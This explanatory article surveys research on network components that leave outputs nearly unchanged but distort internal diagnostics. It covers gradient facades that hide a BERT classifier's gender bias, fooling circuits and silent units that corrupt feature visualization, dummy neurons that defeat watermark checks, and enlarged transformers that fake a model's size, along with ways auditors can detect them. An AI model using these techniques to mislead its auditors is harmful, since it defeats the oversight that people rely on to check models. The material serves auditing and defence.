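# Detecting parts of a neural network that leave its outputs unchanged but distort internal measurements

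## What it means for a part to affect measurements but not outputs

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word or a label. People study a network's internal workings by measuring things such as which input words matter most, what a component responds to, and what information the intermediate numbers hold. Some networks contain components that barely affect the output but account for most of the result of such a measurement. A developer can add such a component to mislead an outside examiner, and ordinary training produces similar ones by accident. Methods for finding them come from interpretability research (the study of how networks arrive at their outputs), model compression, and formal verification.

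Here, the auditor is the examiner with access to the network's internals, and the developer is the organisation that built the network. A diagnostic is any measurement of a model's internals.

### Inside a network

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes each result through a simple function. The numbers that come out are the layer's activations, and training sets the weights and biases. A common choice for the simple function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, give an example small enough to work by hand, with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

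h1 = ReLU(−2·x1 + x2 + 1)  
h2 = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 + 1)  
y1 = 2·h1 − h2 + 2  
y2 = −h1 − 2·h2 + 2

When both inputs are 0, both hidden units equal 1 and the outputs are 3 and −1. In a classifier, these outputs are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which here gives 98% for the first class and 2% for the second. Language models do the same over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their layers also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

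A part is any piece of a network that an examiner can single out. It may be a weight, a unit such as h1, a channel, an attention head, a layer or a sub-network. It may also be a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of activations.

### What the diagnostics measure

A gradient is a slope. It gives the rate at which the output, or the loss (a number that scores how wrong a prediction is), changes as one input changes slightly. Gradient attribution turns these slopes into a score for each token or pixel. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, define the score of the token at position i as

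a_i = |∇_{x_i}L · x_i| / Σ_j |∇_{x_j}L · x_j|

where x_i is the token's embedding (the list of numbers that stands for it inside the model), L is the loss on the model's prediction, and ∇_{x_i}L is the gradient of that loss with respect to the embedding. The dot product combines the two lists into one number, and the division makes all the scores add up to 1.

Researchers had reasons to trust gradients. As Wang and colleagues note, a gradient depends on all of the model's parameters, describes a linear model completely, and closely approximates any other model near the given input. The benchmark *Pando* (2026) gives auditors a further reason to use them. In it, an examiner sees ten queries with their responses, sometimes with readings from internal tools, and has to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. When the model explained itself faithfully, questioning it worked at least as well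 as any internal method. Gradient attribution stood out among the internal methods when explanations were absent or unfaithful, which is the case auditors have most reason to worry about.

A probe is a small classifier that an auditor trains to predict a property, such as whether a statement is a lie, from a model's activations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the general method: collect information from the model, pair it with known answers, fit the probe on some of the pairs and score it on the rest. (They use the word "probe" more broadly, to include classifiers that see only the model's outputs.) A high score means that the activations contain enough information to recover the property, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

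Feature visualization is mostly used on image models. It starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to make a chosen unit as active as possible. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with attribution, which concerns the response to one particular input, whereas a visualization aims to show what a unit is sensitive to in general.

### Three strengths of inertness

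A part is inert if removing it leaves the outputs unchanged. This definition is incomplete unless it specifies for which inputs and to what precision, and tests that sound alike often establish quite different things.

The strictest version is exact inertness on all inputs, meaning that f(x) = f′(x) for every possible x, where f is the network with the part and f′ is the network without it. Eleftheriadis and colleagues call this relation strict equivalence. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same condition to define dummy neurons, which are added neurons that provably leave the output unchanged on every input. Its simplest example is a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, so its activation never reaches the next layer.

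Exact inertness on a stated input distribution is a weaker property than exact inertness on all inputs. In the small network above, suppose that x1 is always 1 and x2 lies between 0 and 1. Then −2·x1 + x2 + 1 is never positive, so h1 is always zero and deleting it changes nothing. On the input (0, 0), however, deleting h1 moves the logits from 3 and −1 to 1 and 0, and the probability of the leading class falls from 98% to 73%. An auditor who tested only inputs in this range would be wrong to conclude that h1 is inert on all inputs.

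The same gap appears in large models. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through OPT, a family of language models with ReLU units. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter version, over 70% of the neurons never activated. Voita and colleagues point out that either nothing can activate these neurons, or they correspond to patterns so rare that the text never included one. Running more text can rule out the first possibility for a given neuron by activating it, but cannot confirm that nothing would.

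A part can also be made silent on purpose. Geirhos and colleagues added silent units, which do not activate on any training image, to the image classifier ResNet-50. The visualizations of all 512 units in one layer became nearly identical, while the network's validation accuracy did not change.

In practice, most claims that a part is inert allow some tolerance. Eleftheriadis and colleagues define two such tolerances. One requires the two networks' outputs to differ by less than a chosen ε, and the other requires only that both networks pick the same top class. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) applies both definitions to a given subset of inputs, so a claim can be limited in both precision and scope.

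A part's output effect is how much removing the part changes the network's output distribution, usually measured by KL divergence or the share of predictions that change. The size of the effect depends on the measure used. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and removing a part changes these to 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15. The top class stays the same, but the largest change in any probability is 0.1, and the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between old and new probabilities, is about 0.02.

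Accuracy is an even looser measure. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing more than 21% of attention heads kept average accuracy within 1% of the original on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The same was true of zeroing more than 14% of heads on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. These are useful findings about redundancy, but accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, as long as there are as many new correct answers as new errors. Small differences can also add up over a series of removals. Even if each removal leaves the network within ε of the previous version, the final network can be well outside ε of the original.

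### Diagnostic share, and a function that separates it from output effect

Diagnostic share is the fraction of a diagnostic's value that comes from one part. It is easiest to define for gradients. When an output is the sum of contributions from several parts, its gradient is the sum of their gradients, and a part's share is the size of its gradient divided by the sum of the sizes of all the parts' gradients. For a diagnostic that does not split into a sum, such as a visualization, an auditor can compare the measurement with and without the part.

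A part can have a tiny output effect and a large diagnostic share, because the two quantities depend on different properties of a function. An output depends on the function's value and a gradient on its slope. Consider

f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2)

A sine always lies between −1 and 1, so deleting the sine term changes f by at most 0.01. But the derivative of f with respect to x2 is 10·cos(1000·x2), which equals 10 at x2 = 0, while the derivative with respect to x1 is 3 everywhere. The sine term therefore supplies 10 of the 13 units of gradient at x2 = 0, or 77%. An auditor who ranked the inputs by gradient at that point would report that f depends mainly on x2. If x1 stood for an attribute the model shouldn't use, such as an applicant's sex, the auditor would badly understate its role.

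The 77% is x2's share of the plain gradient sizes. The formula for a_i also multiplies each gradient by the input, but this does not reliably prevent the distortion. With f in place of the loss, the formula gives x2 a score of zero at x2 = 0, but a score of 77% at x1 = 1 and x2 ≈ 0.999, where the cosine is again 1.

Gradients still approximate the model near the input, but only over a very small distance. The slope of 10 predicts changes fairly well for steps in x2 of up to about 0.001. For a step of 0.1, it predicts a change of 1, but the true change cannot exceed 0.02.

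Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give the general version. Adding ε·sin(m·x) to a model's loss changes the loss by at most ε, but can change the gradient by up to m·ε for each input. With ε fixed, increasing m can make the gradient arbitrarily misleading. They also describe how something similar could happen unintentionally. When a model is very confident, its loss and the loss gradient are both close to zero, so even slight noise left over from training can dominate the gradient.

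How much a part can distort a gradient depends on how strictly it is inert. If a part is exactly inert on all inputs, the network computes the same function with and without it, so no gradient of the output with respect to the input can reveal the part or be distorted by it. Statistics computed on activations or weights still can. Whether a part is inert also depends on whether the output is taken to be the probabilities or the logits. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because softmax cancels any term the logits share. The gradient of each single logit does change, however, and can take any form. They note that much of the work on attribution used these single-logit gradients.

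A part that has exactly no effect on outputs over a stated distribution can still affect slopes measured there. If x2 is 0 in all of an auditor's data, the sine term is exactly zero on every example, but its slope is still 10. A slope depends on values at nearby inputs, which may lie outside the data.

Probes go wrong in a different way, because a probe can use anything that varies in the activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) separates two properties of a direction in activation space: whether it varies with a concept, and whether changing it can alter the output. Suppose a layer has two activations and the next layer uses only their sum. The difference between them might track perfectly whether a sentence is true, and a probe would find it, but changing the difference while keeping the sum fixed would not affect any later computation. Such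 a direction is usually called disconnected. The probe would be accurate, but the auditor would learn nothing from it about what drives the model's behaviour.

Feature visualization can be misleading because of the inputs it uses. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the optimized images usually produce much larger activations than natural images do. A part that stays at zero when activations are in the natural range can become active beyond that range, and the visualization then shows a response that never occurs in normal use.

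### Why this matters to an auditor

An auditor who can only send queries and read replies cannot detect an inert part, which by definition does not change the replies. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) similarly notes that varying inputs and observing outputs will not reveal that a developer has edited a model's parameters. To test the value of internal access, Goyal and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a developer had reported a classifier's real response to a query or its response to some other input. Access to internals was decisive for this task, and the early hidden layers helped most.

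Demand for internal measurements is also growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that he and his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic have become more concerned that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models improve, which makes it more urgent to monitor internal activations. Six AI companies have also agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

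Internal access helps only if the diagnostics reflect what the model does, and a developer under audit may prefer that they do not. Wang and colleagues assume such a developer and show that an added sub-network, which they call a facade, can mislead gradient-based analysis while barely changing the model's predictions. An auditor therefore needs to test the parts of the model that produce a measurement, as well as take the measurement.

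An auditor can use four kinds of test. Ablation replaces a part's value with zero, an average or a value from another input, and measures how much the outputs change. Pruning permanently deletes the parts with the lowest importance scores, after which the auditor can repeat the internal measurement to see whether it has changed. An equivalence check compares two networks, such as a model with and without a suspect part. The aim is either to prove that their outputs agree on every permitted input or to find an input where they differ. A search for weight anomalies looks for parameter patterns that ordinary training rarely produces.

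## Known cases built on purpose

Researchers have built networks with surplus parts of this kind, mostly to show that a diagnostic can mislead. These networks are useful for testing detection methods because the builder knows exactly what was added. Three constructions have been studied in detailed experiments. The facade misleads gradient attribution, fooling circuits and silent units mislead feature visualization, and dummy neurons mislead direct checks of weights or activations.

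### The facade

Wang and colleagues start with a language model that has already learned a task and add a much smaller network to it, the facade. Both networks read the same text, and the merged model adds up their outputs:

f̃(y|x) = f_orig(y|x) + g(y|x)

Here f_orig is the original model, g is the facade, x is the text and y is one of the possible answers. The researchers trained the facade to concentrate gradient attribution on tokens they had chosen in advance and to give every answer the same score. One facade classified about as well as guessing, getting 48.5% of examples right on a two-class task and 32.9% on a three-class task.

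However, the facade's scores cannot be exactly equal, because softmax would then cancel them and leave the loss gradient unchanged. To affect the gradient, the scores must differ slightly between answers, by amounts that vary with the input. Like the term 0.01·sin(1000·x2) in the earlier example, the facade has small values and steep slopes. It can therefore leave the network's outputs unchanged only within a tolerance.

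The main experiments used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (inference), answering questions about a passage, and telling surgeons from physicians by their biographies. The merged model gave the same prediction as the original on 99% of the sentiment examples and 98% of the inference examples, but its gradients changed a great deal. The table gives the share of examples where the first word got the highest attribution score, before and after Wang and colleagues added a facade targeting it. "Gradient" is the plain attribution formula a_i. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise added.

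| Task | Gradient, before | Gradient, after | SmoothGrad, before | SmoothGrad, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3% | 99.5% | 7.9% | 98.3% |
| Inference | 0.6% | 98.3% | 1.1% | 97.1% |
| Question answering | 0.5% | 49.0% | 0.4% | 62.7% |
| Surgeon or physician | 5.8% | 97.4% | 6.4% | 87.9% |

The averaging in SmoothGrad would remove the slope of the sine term, which changes sign every 0.003 units of x2. It did little against the facade, probably because the facade had learned to produce large gradients on any input, including the noisy copies that SmoothGrad averages over. The facade had little effect on a third method, Integrated Gradients.

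The first word's share of the attribution gives a rough estimate of how much of the merged model's attribution comes from the facade. On the sentiment task, the first word receives 6.2% of the attribution in the original model, 99.3% in the facade alone and 67.8% in the merged model. If the merged attribution were a simple blend of the other two, the facade would supply about two-thirds of it. The true figure may differ because gradients from the two networks can partly cancel. Even so, the facade appears to supply most of the attribution while changing about 1% of the predictions.

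A second kind of facade targets stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "of". On the sentiment task, it raised the share of reviews in which a stop word ranked highest from 13.9% to 97.2%. Facades also distorted the results of other tools that rely on gradients. Input reduction repeatedly deletes the token with the lowest attribution and stops when the prediction is about to change, so the remaining words should be the important ones. Stop words made up 21.7% of the remaining words in the original sentiment model and 61.5% in the merged model. HotFlip replaces the token with the largest gradient until the prediction changes. One replacement was enough for 31.7% of sentiment examples in the original model. With the first-word facade, a similar share of examples needed two, because HotFlip typically used its first replacement on the first word.

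The facade worked least well on question answering. The first word's share of the attribution rose only from 1.0% to 11.4%, and the share of stop words in the reduced questions rose only from 24.2% to 28.1%. The stop-word facade also lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 77.0% to 73.4%. The method also worked on an LSTM, an older type of language network than BERT. When Wang and colleagues repeated the sentiment experiment with an LSTM, the first word had the highest attribution in 81% of examples, up from 2%.

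The biography task shows how a developer might hide a model's bias. Wang and colleagues trained a biased classifier by removing nine in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians from its data. They then merged it with a stop-word facade from the sentiment task, without retraining the facade. The average attribution of a gender pronoun fell from 0.017 to 0.006 with the Gradient method and from 0.017 to 0.007 with SmoothGrad. Under the Gradient method, pronouns scored 15% above the average token in the original model and 56% below it in the merged one. An auditor would conclude from these scores that gender hardly mattered, although the model's accuracy moved only from 95.85% to 95.53%. Because pronouns barely stood out even in the original model, this case shows that a facade can hide a weak signal but doesn't show how well it would hide a strong one.

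The facade leaves two traces. The first is the merged model's size. Each layer of the original model carries 768 numbers per token and each layer of the facade carries 256, for a total of 1,024. BERT-large, the bigger published version of BERT, has the same width, and its standard code can load and run the merged model. The size would therefore look normal to an auditor unless they knew that the developer had started from the smaller version. The second trace is the separation between the two networks, which exchange no information until their outputs are combined at the end, so in the basic construction all the weights that would connect them are zero.

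### Fooling circuits and silent units

Geirhos and colleagues built two kinds of network components that mislead feature visualization. Both rely on the difference between photographs and the artificial images that visualization produces.

A fooling circuit contains a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an artificial image. This output works as a switch between two ordinary units. Let f be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers, d the activation of a unit that responds to doughnuts, e the classifier's output and k a large constant. The circuit computes

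B = max(0, d − k·e)  
C = max(0, f + k·e − k)  
A = B + C

Suppose k is 100, f is 5 and d is 2. For a photograph, e is 1, so B is 0, C is 5 and A is 5, the same as the feather unit. For an artificial image with the same f and d, e is 0, so B is 2, C is 0 and A is 2, the same as the doughnut unit. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in every image that the classifier correctly recognizes as a photograph. But an auditor who visualizes A will see a doughnut, because only d can increase A on artificial images.

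Geirhos and colleagues added a circuit of this kind to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier. In one version, visualizing each unit produced the image that belonged to a unit 100 places away. In another, it produced the Mona Lisa. The network's top answer was correct for 68.744% of photographs, down from 69.146%, and the correct answer was among its top five for 88.330%, down from 88.858%. These small losses come from the switch, which sorted 99.49% of unseen images correctly. Visualization software usually shifts, scales and rotates the image a little at each step. Turning this off produced quite different pictures, but the switch detected them just as accurately.

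Silent units need no classifier. Each one adds a second term to the normal activation y of an existing unit:

ȳ = y + ReLU(s + b)

where s is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and b is a strongly negative bias. Suppose that no photograph ever pushes s above 10, and that b is −10. The added term is then zero for every photograph, and ȳ equals y. Visualization searches for extreme activations, however. Once s reaches 50, the added term contributes 40 and can steer the rest of the search. This is how the silent units in ResNet-50 made a whole layer's visualizations look alike without any loss of accuracy. The method also worked on an earlier layer, on two layers at once, and when the visualization started from a photograph instead of noise.

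Visualizations do not always activate a unit much more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the experiment on a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause errors, and found that some photographs activated a unit more strongly than its visualization did. The added units could still control the visualizations, but only in a version that sometimes activated on photographs, and accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%.

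The main sign of a silent unit is that it never fires on natural images. Silence alone is weak evidence of tampering, because ordinary training also produces silent units, as Voita and colleagues found in language models. A unit that is silent on natural images but becomes strongly active during visualization is more suspicious. In a fooling circuit, unit B is zero on nearly every photograph and the classifier's output is nearly always 1. The classifier also takes its input directly from the image but controls units at the far end of the network, which is an unusual connection. Geirhos and colleagues accept that detection is easy once an auditor knows which method to look for, but add that the range of possible methods is vast.

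### Dummy neurons

Yan and colleagues set out to defeat a measurement used to check who owns a network. Some developers embed a secret message, called a watermark, in a network so that they can later prove that a copy is theirs. The owner reads a white-box watermark from the network's weights or activations. A thief therefore has a reason to mislead whoever examines the network, but wants to keep the stolen model working.

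Yan and colleagues describe three algebraic types of dummy neuron, all easy to see in the small network from the introduction. In that network, h1 = ReLU(−2·x1 + x2 + 1) has outgoing weights of 2 to y1 and −1 to y2, and the logits at the input (0, 0) are 3 and −1.

The simplest type is a neuron whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero. Suppose a builder adds the neuron h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 3) with outgoing weights of 0. At (0, 0) its activation is 3, but it adds 0 to both logits. If the incoming weights and bias are zero instead, the activation is always zero and the outgoing weights can take any value.

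A cancelling group is a set of neurons that have the same incoming weights and whose outgoing weights to each output sum to zero. Suppose h3, h4 and h5 all compute ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1). Their outgoing weights are 5, −2 and −3 to the logit y1, and −1, 4 and −3 to the logit y2. At (0, 0) each activation is 1, so the group adds 5 − 2 − 3 = 0 to y1 and −1 + 4 − 3 = 0 to y2. At (1, 1) each activation is 3, and the contributions still cancel.

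The group is inert only as a whole. If an auditor deletes h3 alone, the logits at (0, 0) change from 3 and −1 to −2 and 0. The network then predicts the second class, whose probability rises from 2% to 88%. A test that removes one neuron at a time would rank h3 as very important.

A split neuron replaces one of the network's own neurons with several copies that have the original incoming weights and whose outgoing weights sum to the original ones. For example, two copies of h1 could have outgoing weights of 5 and −3 to y1, which sum to 2, and of 1 and −2 to y2, which sum to −1. The output stays the same on every input. But deleting the second copy changes the logits at (0, 0) from 3 and −1 to 6 and 1, and deleting both removes h1's contribution. An auditor can remove the surplus without changing the output only by merging the copies and adding up their outgoing weights. A split neuron therefore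 meets Yan and colleagues' definition, which concerns adding neurons, but simple deletion would not show its copies to be inert.

Yan and colleagues tested nine published watermarking schemes on networks that classify, generate or caption images. The networks performed identically before and after the change, to the precision reported. One image classifier, for instance, scored 91.55% both times. The watermark checks failed, for two different reasons.

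The first reason is the shape of the layer. An early scheme averages the weights of a chosen layer, multiplies the result by a fixed matrix and reads the message from the signs of the product. Extra neurons make the layer larger, so the matrix no longer fits and the calculation cannot run. Eight of the nine schemes had this problem. It is a serious weakness in a legal dispute, but the examiner can at least tell from the crash that something has changed.

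To test whether the message was still readable, Yan and colleagues added a repair step that deletes the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer has its expected size. The message usually came out badly damaged. An intact watermark gives 0% wrong bits, and random guessing gives about 50%. The one scheme that could run without repair gave 57.57% wrong bits after a cancelling group was added, and a scheme that reads activations gave 47.59% after neuron splitting. In most cases, the researchers counted the watermark as removed after adding fewer than 5% extra neurons. One scheme, which stores its message in the pattern of connections that remain after pruning, held up well once the repair step had restored the layer's size. The nine schemes reported as failing therefore include some that gave a wrong reading and at least one that mainly needed better software.

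How much dummy neurons distort a measurement also depends on their type. Yan and colleagues also tried DeepJudge, a test that decides whether one model is a copy of another partly by measuring the distance between their hidden activations. An exact copy has a distance of 0, and on one of the measures a distance below 1.79 counts as evidence of copying. After the repair step, a copy with cancelling groups had a distance of 259.20 and looked unrelated. A copy with split neurons had a distance of 0.03, and it also stayed below the threshold on the three other activation measures. This may be because split neurons only duplicate activations the network already had, whereas cancelling groups add new ones.

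Dummy neurons also leave algebraic traces. A neuron whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero is easy to find. In their basic form, the members of a cancelling or split group share the same incoming weights, so they are active on the same inputs and their activations stay in proportion. In networks with branches, several later layers may take input from the same group, and Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* that a cancelling group must cancel in each of those layers separately, or the output would change. They extended dummy neurons to four branching image classifiers, then used these regularities to remove the neurons and recover the watermark in every test. All the tests used small images of handwritten digits, and the method does not carry its corrections across attention layers, so the result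 may not extend to language models.

Builders can disguise the structure of all these parts, so the absence of an obvious trace does not show that a network is clean.

### How strictly each part is inert

The constructions differ in how closely the altered network matches the original and on which inputs. Geirhos and colleagues tested their parts on two collections beyond the usual photographs. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs of the kinds of object the classifiers had learned to name, and NINCO has 5,878 photographs of other things. Silent units left all 15,878 predictions unchanged. The fooling circuit left 99.52% unchanged on ImageNet-V2 and 98.62% on NINCO.

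| Part | Inputs on which it is inert | Precision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facade | Text from the task | Approximate | 98% to 99% identical predictions |
| Fooling circuit | Natural images | Approximate | 98.62% to 99.52% identical predictions |
| Silent units | Natural images | Exact where the units stay at zero | 100% identical predictions |
| Dummy neurons | All inputs | Exact, apart from rounding | Mathematical proof |

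How little a part can change the network's function depends on the diagnostic it has to distort. A facade must change the function at least slightly near the data. A silent unit can leave the output for every photograph unchanged, but it must change what the network computes on artificial images. Dummy neurons do not need to change the function anywhere, because a watermark check reads the weights or activations directly.

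An auditor with an unmodified copy of the network could detect a facade or a fooling circuit by finding an input on which the two networks give different outputs. For a fooling circuit, most such inputs are artificial images that a normal test set would not contain. Dummy neurons never change the outputs, so the auditor has to examine the internals to find them.

Dummy neurons have no effect at all on the network's outputs, so they cannot alter input gradients, but they could still interfere with a probe. Yan and colleagues worked on watermarks, but a cancelling group creates the kind of disconnected direction that Makelov and colleagues describe. The activations in the group rise and fall together, but the outgoing weights cancel, so this movement has no effect on the next layer. A probe on the group's own layer could still learn to use it.

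### Later constructions and real-world use

Some later methods distort a diagnostic without adding parts to the network. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) describes how to retrain an existing network so that visualizing one unit produces a chosen image. The retraining changes how the unit responds to the artificial images generated during the visualization search, while a second training goal keeps its response to natural images roughly the same. In a ResNet-50, the visualization of the wolf spider unit was changed to resemble a Dalmatian. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%, but the unit separated wolf spiders from other images as well as before.

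In a second example, Bareeva and colleagues trained a weapon detector to classify assault rifles as harmless, then altered the visualization of its internal rifle feature to show a penguin. The detector still misclassified the rifles, and it recognised 98.04% of other weapons, down from 99.30%. An auditor who relied on the visualization would have no reason to connect the feature with rifles.

This method reduces accuracy less in larger networks. Among 16 networks of different sizes, the narrowest lost between 30 and 51 percentage points of accuracy, and the widest lost between 2 and 5. An auditor cannot find the manipulation by deleting a surplus part, because the altered unit also contributes to the network's normal function. The manipulation does leave evidence in the natural images that activate the unit most strongly. For the rifle feature, the top 100 images before and after retraining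 had an overlap of 0.84 (1 means identical sets), and none of them showed the penguin species in the false visualization.

*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) also uses retraining, on the image classifier AlexNet. Its first method changed the visualizations but had little effect on the attribution scores that researchers use to decide which channels work together. A second method also changed the groups of channels identified from those scores. Misleading one diagnostic therefore does not necessarily mislead another, but a developer can target more than one.

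*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows how to enlarge a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, without changing its outputs. The attack targets customers who pay for a large model and receive a cryptographic proof that the provider ran it. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning that it does not reveal the weights. In one version, the provider widens a small model with repeated copies of its internal activations, then combines the copies at the end so that the logits match those of the small model exactly. This is similar to splitting a neuron into several copies that together make the original contribution. The attack makes the model's declared size misleading, but it leaves a trace in the form of repeated blocks of weights that do not exchange information.

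There is no public record of a developer planting any of these parts in a deployed model. Wang and colleagues describe their facade as a worst-case stress test, and Geirhos and colleagues write that the situation they consider "may rarely be plausible". The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because outside examiners seldom get the weights of commercial models.

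## Comparing several measurements of the same model

An auditor usually doesn't know whether a model contains a facade or anything similar. Testing every part takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to check first whether a measurement is misleading, and look for the part responsible only if it is. The easiest check is to measure the same thing with methods that depend on different properties of the network. A facade has steep slopes but nearly constant values, so it should distort a measurement of the slope at one point but have little effect on a measurement of how the output changes over a distance.

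### Four ways to score the inputs

The auditor picks one prediction and one number to explain, such as the probability of the predicted class. A single logit is a poor choice because a term shared by all the logits can distort its gradient. Such a term cancels in the difference between two logits. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) applies this idea to heat maps of the image regions behind a classifier's decision. It compares the predicted class's logit with the average of the other logits. This made it much harder to manipulate the maps by training the model so that they highlight irrelevant regions, such as the image border.

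The auditor then scores every token or pixel in four ways:

- **Plain gradient.** This is the slope at the input, usually multiplied by the input.
- **Finite input changes.** The auditor replaces one input at a time and records how much the output changes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the version for text, occlusion, which masks or replaces each token or group of tokens. It takes one run of the model per replacement.
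- **Integrated Gradients.** This method averages the gradient along a path that ends at the input.
- **A black-box method.** LIME and SHAP use only the model's outputs. As Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) explain in *SHLIME*, LIME samples points around the input and fits a simple linear model to the results, while SHAP varies which subset of the features is present.

The raw scores are on different scales, so it is better to compare rankings. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines feature agreement as the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. If two methods each list their top five words and two words appear on both lists, their agreement is 0.4.

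### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input i as

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the model's output, x is the input and x′ is a baseline that represents the absence of information, such as a black image or a text whose embeddings are all zero. The formula averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the change in input i between those two points.

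The scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the change in the output:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change, so a steep slope that soon reverses adds almost nothing to the sum.

The earlier example f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2) shows the difference this makes. The table gives the scores at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. The true change in f between these two points is 3.008. Shapley values are what SHAP estimates.

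| Method | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 5.62 | 8.62 |
| Resetting one input to 0 | 3 | 0.008 | 3.008 |
| Integrated Gradients, exact | 3 | 0.008 | 3.008 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 3 | −1.74 | 1.26 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 0.008 | 3.008 |

The gradient ranks x2 first, while every method that measures a change over the whole distance gives it almost nothing.

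Shorter steps can also reveal the problem. At x2 = 0, the gradient with respect to x2 is 10. The average slope is 8.4 over a step of 0.001, −0.54 over a step of 0.01, and −0.05 over a step of 0.1. A part that never changes the output by more than ε can change the difference between two outputs by at most 2ε, so it can change the average slope over a step of length s by at most 2ε/s. For the sine term and a step of 0.1, this limit is 0.2. A very small step only reproduces the gradient, so the auditor should try several step sizes.

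The ten-step row shows an error that can occur in practice. A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient at a limited number of points. In Sundararajan and colleagues' version, each point lies at the far end of its step. Ten points are too few to follow a wave that repeats about 159 times between 0 and 1. The score for x2 is badly wrong, but the total of 1.26 is also far from 3.008, so the auditor can tell that something is wrong.

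Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check to all users of the method. They find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true change, and advise adding steps when it is further off. For the sine term, 100 steps give x2 a score of −0.03 and a total of 2.97. But 159 steps give a score of 8.48, because the points then fall at almost the same place on every wave. The error is again visible in the total, which is 11.48. A gap of this kind does not prove tampering, since Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for an ordinary translation network whose output was very nonlinear.

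Completeness also constrains only the total, so large errors can cancel. Suppose the added term is 0.01·sin(1000·(x2 − x3)), which still changes the output by at most 0.01. On the straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), x2 and x3 are always equal, so the sine stays at its steepest point. Exact Integrated Gradients gives 10 to x2 and −10 to x3, and the total is still correct. If the baseline for x3 is 0.5 instead of 0, both scores shrink to within 0.01 of zero. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation from several baselines.

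### The facade under Integrated Gradients

Wang and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients on the same models in which their facade had distorted the plain gradient. The table shows how often the first word received the highest score. For the last column, they first retrained the original model to make its own gradients small.

| Task | Original model | With facade | With facade, original gradients reduced |
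|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |
| Inference | 0.3% | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| Question answering | 5.6% | 5.6% | not tested |
| Surgeon or physician | 1.0% | 2.9% | not tested |

On the sentiment task, the plain gradient's figure for the model with the facade was 99.5%, so an auditor who used both methods would see a difference of almost 97 percentage points. The difference was about 6 points in the original model.

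In the biography classifier, Integrated Gradients scored gender pronouns 54% above the average token with the facade in place, compared with 43% above in the original model. It therefore still detected the bias that the facade masked in the plain gradient.

The sentiment result in the last column shows a serious weakness in comparing methods. Retraining the original model lowered its accuracy only from 92.7% to 92.4%, but Integrated Gradients then ranked the first word highest in almost half of the examples. A facade aimed at stop words had a similar effect, raising their rate from 10.0% to 46.7%. The plain gradient ranked the first word highest in 99.7% of examples, so the two methods still disagreed, but the auditor could no longer treat Integrated Gradients as correct. The effect was much smaller on the inference task, and two tasks are too few to show which result is typical.

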